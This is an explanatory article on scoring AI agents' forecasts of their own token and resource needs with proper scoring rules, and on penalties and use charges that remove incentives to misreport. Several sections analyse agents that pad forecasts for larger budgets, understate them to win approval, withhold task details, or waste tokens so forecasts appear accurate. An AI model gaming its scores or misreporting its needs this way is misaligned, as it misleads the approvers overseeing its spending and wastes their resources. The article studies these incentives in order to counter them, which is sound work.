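# Scoring AI agents' forecasts of their own resource needs with proper scoring rules

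## How a scored resource forecast works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to pick its next step, often for dozens of steps without supervision. Every step uses tokens, the short pieces of text that model companies count to measure and bill usage, and some agents can also spend money or use computer time. The total is hard to know before the run ends. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that two runs of the same coding task can differ up to thirtyfold in tokens.

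In a scored resource forecast, the agent states beforehand what it expects a task to cost, and a formula scores that forecast against the actual cost. The scores form a track record that helps determine how much the agent may later spend without closer review. Researchers have studied these parts separately, but no published system seems to combine them all.

### One request from start to finish

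Before fixing a bug in a large codebase, a coding agent can inspect the code and forecast how many tokens it will use. In *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), each agent inspected the workspace with its full set of tools and then gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its expected token use. A 95th percentile of 2 million tokens means that the agent estimates a 5% chance of needing more.

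The forecast goes to the approver, the person or program that decides whether the agent gets the resources. The approver usually knows less than the agent because it has only a short description of the bug, while the agent has seen the code and will choose the method. The description alone is a poor guide to how many tokens the fix will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task, and the two rankings agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nearly 7% of the tasks that experts estimated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

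The approver would like to use what the agent knows about its resource needs. But an agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to pad its forecast, because a larger budget makes it less likely to run out halfway. Padding means forecasting more than the agent believes the task needs, and the score is meant to penalize it.

Next the approver grants a budget, which need not equal the forecast. The approver might grant the 95th percentile of the agent's forecast for an urgent fix and the median for a minor one, with a check-in if the money runs out.

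While the agent works, a meter outside it counts what it uses, because an agent that counted its own usage could make any forecast look accurate. Ouyang and colleagues took their counts from the model provider's response to each request, including retries. The meter has to count the text the agent reads as well as the text it writes. In their tests, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on real software bugs, 99% of the tokens were input, mostly text that the model had to reread at every step.

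When the run ends, the formula turns the forecast and the metered total into a score, which is added to the agent's track record. At the next request, the approver reads the new forecast alongside that record. Good scores may raise the agent's approval limit, the amount below which a request passes without closer review, and bad scores may lower it. Without a consequence like this, the score gives the agent no incentive. A developer can also build the score into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) for a model's confidence in its answers, but not for costs.

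### What makes a scoring rule proper

The scoring formula affects which forecast the agent should report. Suppose the agent believes that the bug fix has a 40% chance of using 100,000 tokens, a 35% chance of 200,000, a 15% chance of 400,000 and a 10% chance of 2 million, because a small bug occasionally hides a large one. The mean is 370,000 tokens and the median is 200,000. An approver might naturally score the agent by its percentage error relative to actual usage. Under that score, the agent's best report is 100,000, about a quarter of the mean, because an underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate can be off by much more.

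Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed the same problem in a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the price and predicted its true mean each day. A "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist won easily on percentage error and narrowly on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for a forecast should, in advance, either disclose the scoring formula or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and then use a score that fits it.

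A proper scoring rule is a formula that fits in this sense. Let Q be the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it attaches to each possible cost, and let P be what it reports. Write S(P, Q) for the score that the agent expects from reporting P when it believes Q, with higher scores better. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, the rule is proper if

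S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. No other report then has a better expected score than the honest one.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that meteorologists could not agree on a "scale of goodness" for forecasts, and proposed scoring them by the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy worked out the general form of proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to outcomes of any kind, which includes token counts, in a report whose 2007 journal version became a standard reference.

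### The quadratic score and the mean

If the agent reports a single number x and the task then costs y, the quadratic score is

S(x, y) = −(x − y)².

To see which report is best, let μ be the mean of the cost Y under the agent's belief. Split the error into two parts, x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y), then square and average. The cross term drops out because μ − Y averages to zero, which leaves

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)².

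The agent's report x appears only in the second term, which has its minimum, zero, at x = μ. The agent therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the mean, and padding that report by d tokens adds exactly d² to the expected penalty. This assumes the variance is finite.

Long upper tails make this score noisy. In the bug example, 87% of the honest agent's expected penalty comes from the one run in ten that uses 2 million tokens, so a single unlucky run can outweigh a record of careful forecasts. Savage showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, every score that rewards forecasting the mean has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is a convex function, x is the forecast and y is the actual use. Apart from a change of scale, squared error is the only one of these scores that depends solely on the difference between forecast and actual use. One alternative that Gneiting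 lists, y/x − log(y/x) − 1, depends only on their ratio. It penalizes a forecast of 100,000 for a 200,000-token task the same as a forecast of 1 million for a 2-million-token task, and reporting the honest mean is still best. An approver who wants to think in percentages could use this score.

### The pinball loss and quantiles

For setting a budget, the mean is often the wrong target. The approver wants a level that the cost will seldom exceed, which is a quantile forecast. Let τ be the chosen probability, say 0.8, and let q be the level that the agent reports. The pinball loss, which the agent wants to keep low, is

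L(q, y) = τ(y − q) if the cost y is at or above q,

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

At τ = 0.8 each token of overspending costs the agent 0.8 and each token of underspending 0.2, a ratio of four to one. Now let the agent raise its report by one token, and let F(q) be the probability that the cost stays at or below q. With probability F(q) the extra token goes unused and adds 1 − τ to the loss. With probability 1 − F(q) the cost runs over anyway, and the higher report saves τ. The expected change is

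(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

Raising the report q improves the expected score while F(q) is below τ and worsens it once F(q) passes τ. The best report is therefore the level at which F(q) reaches τ, which is the quantile the approver asked for.

For the bug fix, where the 80% quantile is 400,000 tokens, the agent's expected penalties under each score are:

| Report (tokens) | Percentage error | Squared error (billions) | Pinball loss at 80% (tokens) |
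|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 38% | 378.0 | 216,000 |
| 200,000 | 57% | 334.0 | 176,000 |
| 370,000 | 147% | 305.1 | 167,500 |
| 400,000 | 163% | 306.0 | 166,000 |
| 600,000 | 285% | 358.0 | 186,000 |

Every row assumes the same belief, but each column has its lowest value at a different report. An agent that answers 400,000 when asked for its 80% quantile expects to use less, but it isn't padding its forecast, because the request itself calls for a safety margin. Over many tasks, the approver can check whether actual use stays under the reported level about four times in five.

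### Why one number is not enough

If a second task always used close to 370,000 tokens, an agent scored on the mean would give the same forecast for it as for the bug fix. A budget of 400,000 tokens would cover the second task every time but leave the bug fix unfinished one time in ten. A single quantile can also hide the size of the worst case. The right 80% quantile for the bug fix would still be 400,000 tokens if its worst case were 500,000 instead of 2 million. Coding agents' token use varies so much that the approver needs some information about the spread.

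The interval score of Gneiting and Raftery gives the agent a reason to supply one. The agent reports a lower end l and an upper end u, and the cost should fall between them with probability 1 − α. The penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just the width, u − l, if the cost lands inside. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each token outside the range costs as much as twenty tokens of extra width. The formula needs no separate proof. It is the pinball loss for the α/2 quantile plus the pinball loss for the 1 − α/2 quantile, multiplied by 2/α, and the honest quantile is best for each end.

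Ouyang and colleagues applied this score to token forecasts made before the agent began work. The agents' 90% ranges were 354,300 tokens wide on average and contained only 52.7% of the actual token counts. A statistical model trained on earlier runs gave ranges about twice as wide, which contained 82.0%. Its average score was 1.55 million, against 3.33 million for the agents, and lower is better. Since the score is the width plus a penalty for misses, misses account for nearly 3 million of the agents' figure. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had adjusted the model's ranges on a separate set of tasks and made no such correction for the agents. The agents' scores also had no consequences for them, so the result doesn't show whether scoring would have improved their forecasts.

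### Calibrated but uninformative

The penalty is needed because an agent's ranges can contain the actual token use as often as they should and still tell the approver nothing about a particular request. Such an agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if 90% of the company's past tasks used between 50,000 and 3 million tokens, an agent that gives that range for every request will be well calibrated as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast, such as predicting the weather in Seattle on the fourth of July from the historical record for that date. It lacks sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is.

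The method with the narrowest ranges does not always score best. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose uncertainty changed from step to step, and compared three ways of setting 95% ranges. With each method, very nearly 95% of outcomes fell within the ranges. The ranges that followed the true uncertainty at each step had an average width of 4.00 and an average penalty of 9.55 under the interval score. A fixed range that ignored the current state was wider, at 5.45, with a penalty of 16.09. The third method had the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79, but its penalty was 10.64 because its ranges shrank to a single point exactly when uncertainty was greatest. An agent with that habit would give its narrowest ranges for its riskiest tasks, a fault that the interval score penalizes but a count of hits and misses would not reveal.

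An agent's track record of scores depends partly on how hard its tasks are to forecast, so an agent given routine jobs will outscore an equally skilled one given less predictable jobs. Forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For skill scores based on Brier's score, at least, the gain from misstating a forecast shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

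### The assumption that the agent breaks

All of these proofs assume that the agent's report doesn't change the probabilities of its resource use. The quadratic argument, for instance, needs μ and Var(Y) to be the same whatever x the agent reports. The assumption is safe for rain, which a forecast can't affect. McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956, in a passage that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever asks for the forecast. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

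An agent that forecasts its own resource use also does the work that uses those resources, so its forecast can change the outcome. This is called performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical scoring rules fail in general in this setting, though other scores can work under extra conditions.

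In the bug-fix example, the agent can get a squared error of zero by forecasting 2 million tokens, finishing the job with 200,000, and wasting the other 1.8 million on rereading files and rerunning tests. An honest forecast of the mean, followed by normal work, has an expected penalty of 305 billion.

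## Whether scoring stops an agent from padding its forecast

The hard case is an agent that wastes tokens to match its forecast. In the easier case, a task uses the same number of tokens whatever the agent forecasts, and the only question is whether the agent reports what it believes. Suppose the agent faces a refactoring job and believes the median token use is 1 million. Its belief is lognormal, meaning the natural logarithm of token use follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.7. The agent therefore expects about two runs in three to use between 500,000 and 2 million tokens.

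The approver asks for the 80% quantile and scores it by pinball loss. The honest answer is 1.80 million tokens, with an expected penalty of 311,000. Answering 2.45 million raises the expected penalty to 348,000, so an agent that cares only about its score reports honestly. But the deterrent is weak, because a forecast 36% too high raises the expected penalty by only 12%. An agent with a use for the extra budget may accept that increase.

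### What the agent gains from a larger budget

In many cloud systems, people who run jobs must set a limit on the processors and memory that each job may take. The system may slow down or kill a job that exceeds its limit, so people ask for more than the job needs, as Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autopilot*. An AI agent rewarded for finishing tasks has much the same reason to pad its forecast.

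In the simplest model, the approver grants exactly the r tokens that the agent forecasts. Each token of budget is worth v points to the agent, and each unit of penalty costs it λ points. With Y as the cost of the task, the agent chooses r to maximize the expected value of

v × r − λ × penalty(r, Y).

An agent that runs out of budget stops for a check-in and then finishes the job, so the meter records the job's full resource use. If the approver instead ended every run permanently when the budget ran out, the meter could never record use above the forecast, and the score would never penalize the agent for forecasting too little.

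*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) provides the closest general theory. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall and may get a small kickback if the ceremony moves indoors. Even under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster gains by exaggerating when the honest chance of rain falls just short of the mayor's threshold. Boutilier proves that a score that ignores the expert's stake in the decision can't rule this out in general. An agent whose budget rises with every token it forecasts has a reason to pad on every task, while the forecaster has a reason to lie only near the threshold.

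### Padding under the quadratic score

Using the split of squared error into a variance and a squared bias, the agent's expected payoff under the quadratic score is

v r − λ[Var(Y) + (r − μ)²],

where μ is the mean cost under its belief. Raising r by one token adds v to the payoff and takes away 2λ(r − μ). The two balance at

r = μ + v/(2λ).

The padding depends on neither the size of the task nor the agent's uncertainty. If v/λ is 400,000 tokens, the agent adds 200,000 tokens to every forecast, whether the task is a typo fix that should take 50,000 or a rewrite that should take 5 million. An approver who knew v could subtract 200,000 and recover the honest mean. The agent would keep padding by the same amount, because subtracting a constant doesn't change what the agent gains by adding another token to its forecast.

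### Padding under the pinball loss

Under the pinball loss, one more token of forecast still raises the expected penalty by F(r) − τ, the chance that the cost stays at or below r minus the requested quantile level. The agent keeps raising its forecast as long as v exceeds λ(F(r) − τ). It stops where

F(r) = τ + v/λ.

It therefore reports an honest quantile at the wrong level. If v/λ is 0.1, meaning that ten more tokens of budget are worth as much to the agent as one token less of penalty, a request for the 80% quantile gets the 90% quantile. For the refactoring job:

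| v/λ | Quantile reported | Forecast (tokens) | Excess over honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.80 million | none |
| 0.01 | 81% | 1.85 million | 3% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 2.07 million | 15% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 2.45 million | 36% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 3.16 million | 75% |
| 0.19 | 99% | 5.10 million | 183% |
| 0.20 or more | none | no limit | no limit |

In the last row, v/λ reaches 1 − τ. Raising the forecast by a token never adds more than 1 − τ to the expected penalty, so an agent that values budget at that rate has no reason to stop. In practice the approver would have a maximum budget, every request would arrive at that maximum, and the forecasts would carry no information. The threshold is lower for higher quantiles, and for the 95% quantile it is 0.05. The quadratic penalty gets steeper with distance, so it always stops the agent somewhere.

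Below that point, the padding depends on how unsure the agent is. If the standard deviation of the log cost were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same v/λ of 0.1 would raise the forecast only from 1.09 to 1.14 million tokens.

Assuming that every extra token is worth the same to the agent probably overstates its motive to pad, because more budget helps little once the agent is almost sure to finish. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of how Britain could allocate its research supercomputers, models a requested run time as "self-selected insurance". A longer request lowers the risk that the system kills the job, but it usually lengthens the wait in the queue. The study's simulations didn't test this part of the model.

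The same idea carries over to the agent. Let W be what it is worth to the agent to finish without a check-in. The chance of doing so is F(r), so one more token is worth W f(r), where f is the probability density of the cost. The agent now stops where

W f(r) = λ(F(r) − τ).

The padding stays finite because f shrinks toward zero for very large budgets. On the refactoring job, the agent forecasts 2.45 million tokens if it would accept a penalty of up to about 980,000 tokens to avoid a check-in. If it would accept ten times that penalty, its forecast rises only to 4.1 million.

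### Comparing the remedies

An approver can give the score more weight, penalize the agent for the budget it reserves, or make the budget depend less on the forecast. The table shows each change applied to the refactoring job, starting from a constant value per token and a v/λ of 0.1. The honest forecast is 1.80 million tokens.

| Approver's rule | Agent's forecast (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Budget equals forecast | 2.45 million |
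| Score weighs twice as much | 2.07 million |
| Score weighs ten times as much | 1.85 million |
| Charge of v/2 per reserved token | 2.07 million |
| Charge of v per reserved token | 1.80 million |
| Charge of 2v per reserved token | 1.44 million |
| Budget half from forecast, half from past runs | 2.07 million |
| Budget entirely from past runs | 1.80 million |

**Score weight.** Raising the weight λ requires the least knowledge, because it reduces padding whatever v is. It never removes the padding entirely, and under the pinball loss it does little until v/λ is well below 1 − τ. An approver who doesn't know v has to set λ high enough for the largest v the agent might have. A high λ also makes the agent's total reward noisier and the reward for doing the task well relatively less important.

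**Deducting points for reserved budget.** Suppose the agent loses c points for each token it reserves, used or not. The formulas then hold with v − c in place of v, so setting c equal to v makes honest forecasting optimal again. This is the simplest form of Boutilier's solution. The decision maker pays the expert by a proper score and deducts whatever the expert gains from the decision. Boutilier also proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. The approver needn't reveal its budget rule beforehand if it announces the score and promises to deduct the value of whatever budget it grants.

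*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv, 1982) also supports charging for allocated resources, though it involves no forecast score. It examines how a company's headquarters can best divide a resource among divisions that know more than headquarters does. If headquarters can produce enough of the resource, the best process under the paper's assumptions is to let each division pick a price from a schedule and to pay its manager a fixed sum minus the cost of what the division receives.

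The right charge depends on v, which is hard to know. A charge that is too low leaves some padding, and one that is too high makes the agent forecast too little, as the table shows. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, the expert can never gain more than 2δ by misreporting, and that a more strongly curved score reduces how far the expert's report strays from its true belief. Under the quadratic score, an error of δ in the charge biases the forecast by δ/(2λ), so a larger weight λ reduces the bias.

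Under the pinball loss, the approver can also correct for v without charging the agent. It scores the agent at the τ − v/λ level, here 70%, and the agent reports its true 80% quantile. This is equivalent to charging a constant price per forecast token, because adding that price to a kinked penalty only changes the penalty's slopes. The Soviet-style bonus formula for factory managers combines the same two elements.

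*FAIR-Compute* seems to contradict this. It claims that research computing centers encourage users to request too much by charging for reserved capacity instead of useful work. This may be because users don't mind the charge. At DiRAC, a British facility for physics and astronomy, credits expire every quarter and low use triggers a review, so users have little reason to save them. A charge deters an agent from padding its forecast only if the agent has a reason to save its credits.

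One remedy is to separate the forecast from the budget, as researchers have done in supercomputer scheduling. Users estimate how long a job will run, the scheduler uses the estimate to fit short jobs into gaps, and the system kills any job that exceeds it. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson split these two roles in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*. They kept the user's estimate as the kill time, but their scheduler planned with the average run time of that user's last two finished jobs and lengthened the prediction if the job outlasted it. In simulations using records from four machines, the predictions were more accurate and jobs waited less. Users still had reason to pad the kill time, but the padding no longer distorted the scheduler's predictions.

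An approver could do the reverse for an agent by scoring the forecast and setting the budget from past runs. If the forecast has no effect on the budget, v no longer affects the agent's choice of forecast, and honesty is optimal again. But the approver then ignores what the agent has learned by inspecting the task. That loss may be small for now, since Ouyang and colleagues' statistical model gave better-scoring ranges than the agents did, but it grows as agents become better forecasters.

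Once the approver lets the forecast influence the budget, the motive returns in proportion. Let B(r) be the budget that follows a forecast of r, and B′(r) the extra budget per extra token of forecast. Under the pinball loss the agent reports the level

F(r) = τ + B′(r) × v/λ.

Adding a fixed margin to every budget does not change the forecast. Setting each budget halfway between the forecast and past usage halves the shift in the quantile level. Granting one and a half times the forecast increases the shift by half, so the agent forecasts 3.16 million tokens for the refactoring job and receives 4.74 million.

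Boutilier shows that keeping the rule secret can weaken an expert's incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it, because the expert acts on its guess about the rule. An agent that expects larger forecasts to bring larger budgets will pad accordingly, and one that can see past requests and grants can estimate B′(r) from them. Randomizing also leaves some incentive to pad. If the approver ignores the forecast on half of all tasks, chosen at random, the agent expects half the slope and pads as it would under a fixed rule that averaged the two equally.

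An agent can also have a motive to pad when someone else makes the forecast. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker who passes information to a manager, who then forecasts how long the task will take. In one example, the manager's score is quadratic, while the worker's score is twice the forecast minus the actual time. The manager wants to forecast accurately, but the worker gains by holding back any news that would lower the forecast. Bacon and colleagues show that the worker shares everything only if the worker's own score is also proper for the mean. A budget model that relies on the agent's description of the job has the same weakness, because the agent can raise the forecast by leaving out details that would make the job look easier.

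### Forecasts set too low to win approval

If the approver tends to reject large requests, each extra token in the forecast adds to the budget but lowers the chance of approval. Let a be the agent's loss per extra token, which is the proportional fall in the chance of approval multiplied by the value of an approved run to the agent. If a rejected request brings the agent neither gain nor loss, the earlier formulas hold with v − a in place of v. The agent pads its forecast when v exceeds a and forecasts too little when a exceeds v.

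Suppose that on the refactoring job, every extra 100,000 tokens cuts the chance of approval by 2%, and the agent values an approved run as much as avoiding 1 million tokens of penalty. Then a/λ is 0.2, twice v/λ. The agent reports its 70% quantile, 1.44 million tokens, as though it were its 80% quantile.

Padding should be most common for small, routine requests, where approval is almost certain and a is close to zero. Forecasts that are too low should be most common near a known limit, where a few extra tokens can trigger a rejection, or when several agents compete for one job and the smallest request wins. A forum post, *Giving calibrated time estimates can have social costs*, describes a similar pressure to forecast low in an office. Its author, a software engineer, gave longer estimates than colleagues and roughly met them, while the colleagues gave shorter ones and usually overran. The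 author believes that managers came to think less of the accurate forecaster. This is one person's impression, but it shows how a low forecast can benefit the forecaster when the person receiving it gives more weight to the estimate than to whether it is met.

An agent's reasons to overstate and to understate its needs don't generally cancel. *BoPF* (2019) describes a scheduler for shared computing clusters and proves that users have no reason to misstate their needs, because asking for more raises the risk of rejection and asking for less risks getting too little. But the proof assumes that users know exactly what they need and gain nothing from a surplus. An agent that is unsure how much it will need gains from a surplus because it might have to use it.

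*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a cluster of graphics processors, found errors of both kinds. Only about 20% of the requested run times were within a factor of two of the actual time. Many were far too long, but 34.2% of jobs hit their time limit, some of them deliberately. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of this was strategy and how much was bad guessing.

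### Honest error that looks like padding

An agent indifferent to spare budget has v = 0 and no motive to pad, but its forecasts can still be consistently too high. One reason is risk aversion. The proofs assume an agent that maximizes its expected score, and *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic score isn't proper for a risk-averse forecaster. In the bug-fix example, an agent that cared only about its worst possible score would forecast 1.05 million tokens, halfway between the lowest and highest possible token use and far above the mean. If the approver knows the agent's utility function, it can make the score proper for that agent by applying the inverse of that function to it.

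An agent can also forecast too high simply because it misjudges its own needs. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four language models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them. Nothing rewarded a high answer. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, while two small open models gave median estimates below the actual time. Garikaparthi attributes the overestimates to human task durations that the models learned in training, since a model has no access to its own speed.

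Newer agents still overestimate their run time. In *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9 on tasks they completed successfully. An earlier test in the same post shows that a track record can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half for programming tasks, largely regardless of the task. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked as if it padded its forecasts fourfold. But Bai and colleagues found that agents underestimate their token use.

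People's requests are just as hard to interpret. Tsafrir and colleagues suggest that supercomputer users overestimate run times because they fear their jobs will be killed for running too long. But they also cite a study in which users were quite confident in their estimates and probably couldn't have done much better. About 90% of jobs used the same twenty round values, such as one hour, so users seem to have chosen their estimates more by habit than by calculation.

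Whether an agent is padding or honestly overestimating matters when the approver tries to correct its forecasts. If the agent honestly overestimates threefold, dividing its forecasts by three gives sensible budgets, and the agent has no reason to change its forecasts in response. If the agent is padding, the division changes B′(r) and therefore the agent's next forecast, so dividing by three no longer gives the right correction. To test for padding, the approver can fix the budget in advance on a random sample of tasks, tell the agent so, and still score its forecasts. An agent that pads to get more budget should lower its forecasts on those tasks, while one that misjudges its own speed should be as wrong as before.

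## When the agent can spend up to its own forecast

Fixing the budget in advance removes one reason to forecast too high, but an agent that controls its own spending has another. Suppose a task is equally likely to need 2 or 6 units of 100,000 tokens each. Under the quadratic score, the honest forecast is the mean, 4. It misses by 2 units either way, so the agent loses 4 points. If the agent instead spends to the forecast, by forecasting 6 and always spending 6, it loses no points but wastes 4 units when the task turns out to be easy.

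An agent that forecasts honestly has the same temptation once work begins. If it forecasts 4 units in good faith and then finds that the task needs only 2, it can cut its loss from 4 points to zero by wasting 2 more. The approver would have trouble noticing, because the meter records what the agent used, not what the task needed.

The usual remedy is a use charge, a penalty for each unit the agent spends, regardless of its forecast. The charge must be large enough to cancel what the agent gains from waste.

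### Scores that reward both accuracy and thrift

Bacon and colleagues worked out which scores achieve this. In their model, a worker and a forecasting manager each have some private information about how long the task takes at the worker's best effort. The worker can't finish faster than that but can work slowly, or finish and keep quiet about it. Both receive scores that depend only on the forecast and the completion time.

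They want an equilibrium in which the worker shares all relevant information honestly, the manager forecasts the mean best-effort time, the worker works at best effort whatever the forecast was, and the two can't raise their combined score by colluding. The scores described earlier, which reward the worker for holding back news, also allow collusion, since both gain if the manager forecasts high and the worker slows down to match.

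An AI agent that forecasts its own work is like a worker and a manager who always collude, so a single score has to do everything. Write r for the forecast, y for actual use and M for the most that any task can use. For one agent, the theorem of Bacon and colleagues comes down to this: the score must have the form

S(r, y) = f(y) + G(r) + (y − r)G′(r),

where G is a convex function, and it must satisfy

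f′(y) + G′(r) ≤ 0 for all r and y between 0 and M.

The terms with G reward an accurate forecast. Together they give the value at y of the tangent line to G at r. If the agent's resource use y has mean μ, these terms average G(r) + (μ − r)G′(r). G is convex, so it never falls below its tangent lines. The average is therefore at most G(μ), which the agent reaches by forecasting r = μ. The term f(y) discourages spending. It doesn't contain the forecast, so it doesn't change the best forecast as long as the agent wastes nothing.

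Once the forecast r is fixed, one more unit of use changes the score by f′(y) + G′(r), where y is the amount used. If this sum is never positive, as the inequality requires, the agent never gains by using more than the task needs. The plain quadratic score, with G(r) = r² and f(y) = −y², violates the inequality because the sum is 2(r − y), which is positive whenever use is below the forecast.

In their simulations, Bacon and colleagues used a score that passes:

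S(r, y) = C − 2My + 2ry − r²,

where C is a constant. G is still r², but f(y) is now C − 2My, and the sum is 2(r − M), which can't be positive because no forecast exceeds M. With M = 10, the example comes out as follows:

| Agent's strategy | Average quadratic score | New score, easy task | New score, hard task | New score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 4, spend as needed | −4 | C − 40 | C − 88 | C − 64 |
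| Forecast 6, spend as needed | −8 | C − 52 | C − 84 | C − 68 |
| Forecast 6, always spend 6 | 0 | C − 84 | C − 84 | C − 84 |

Honest forecasting with normal work is now best, and wasting tokens is the worst of the three.

This protection adds a use charge that is much larger than the forecast penalty. The new score equals C minus the squared error minus a use charge of 20y − y². For the honest agent, the use charge averages 60 points and the squared error averages 4. In the refactoring job from the previous section, with a median of 1 million tokens and M set at 10 million, the use charge would average about 22 times the forecast penalty. An agent trained on such a score would learn mostly to use fewer tokens, and the charge can also discourage token use that improves the work.

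A smaller charge is enough if the approver knows more about the task. Suppose the approver knows that it needs 2 or 6 units, keeps the quadratic score and charges a constant number of points per unit. The agent's best strategy is then:

| Charge per unit (points) | Forecast | Use when the task is easy | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
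| 4 or more | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Waste stops at 4 points per unit because squared error falls at that rate when an agent that forecast 4 starts to overspend on an easy task. The theorem requires more because it covers every belief the agent might hold about tasks up to size M. Bacon and colleagues acknowledge that other scores may work when the company can rule out some of those beliefs. They also allow for incentives, such as pay and promotion, that already encourage best effort.

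### The charge that the pinball loss needs

The pinball loss needs a much smaller charge. If it has weight λ and targets the τ quantile, an agent whose use is below its forecast reduces its penalty by λ(1 − τ) points for each extra token it uses. A use charge of λ(1 − τ) points per token cancels that gain, and a slightly higher charge means the agent loses points by wasting tokens. The approver can set the charge without knowing M or anything about the task. For an 80% quantile with λ = 1, the charge is 0.2 points per token. On the refactoring job, the total charge averages about 256,000 points, somewhat less than the honest agent's expected forecast penalty of 311,000.

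If the charge c is below λ(1 − τ), the agent spends up to its forecast every time the task needs less. Raising the forecast by one token then costs it c with probability F(r), when it has to fill the gap, and saves λτ the rest of the time. These balance at

F(r) = λτ/(λτ + c).

For the refactoring job, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.8:

| Charge per token (points) | Forecast (tokens) | Average use (tokens) |
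|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.05 | 2.99 million | 3.06 million |
| 0.10 | 2.35 million | 2.47 million |
| 0.15 | 2.02 million | 2.19 million |
| Just under 0.20 | 1.80 million | 2.01 million |
| Just over 0.20 | 1.80 million | 1.28 million |

In the last two rows the forecasts are practically the same, and both match the honest 80% quantile. But just under the threshold the agent wastes about 730,000 tokens per job, more than half of what the job needs. An approver who checked only whether the forecasts were honest would miss this waste. Since the waste disappears all at once, it is safer to set the charge too high than too low.

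The use charge removes an agent's reason to spend more than the task needs, but the agent can still pad its forecast to get a larger budget.

### Weitzman's bonus formula, rewritten for costs

In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman analyzed a factory bonus formula that combined a forecast score with a reward for performance. Planners propose an output target and a bonus, the factory may choose a different target, and the final bonus depends on the target and the factory's actual output. Weitzman pointed out that the formula also works for project costs, with the signs reversed. His example is a firm that builds and runs a pilot nuclear reactor for the US government, which wants an early estimate of the cost but knows less about it than the firm does.

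For an agent, let the approver propose a forecast r₀ and a bonus B₀. The agent chooses its own forecast r, uses y tokens, and receives

B₀ − β(r − r₀) + α(r − y) if y is at or below r,

B₀ − β(r − r₀) − γ(y − r) if y is above r,

with 0 < α < β < γ. Raising the forecast by a token costs β. If the task stays within the forecast, which has probability F(r), the agent gets α back as an extra unspent token. Otherwise it avoids an overrun penalty of γ. At the best forecast,

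αF(r) + γ(1 − F(r)) = β, so F(r) = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With α = 0.8, β = 1 and γ = 1.8, the agent forecasts its 80% quantile. The Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. If both gaps are exactly 30%, the formula gives the median.

This formula is another way to write the pinball loss with a use charge. Apart from a constant, the agent loses β for every token it uses, plus a pinball loss with weight λ = γ − α. The smallest charge that prevents waste is λ(1 − τ), which here equals β − α. The actual charge, β, is higher by α, the amount the agent earns for each token it leaves unspent.

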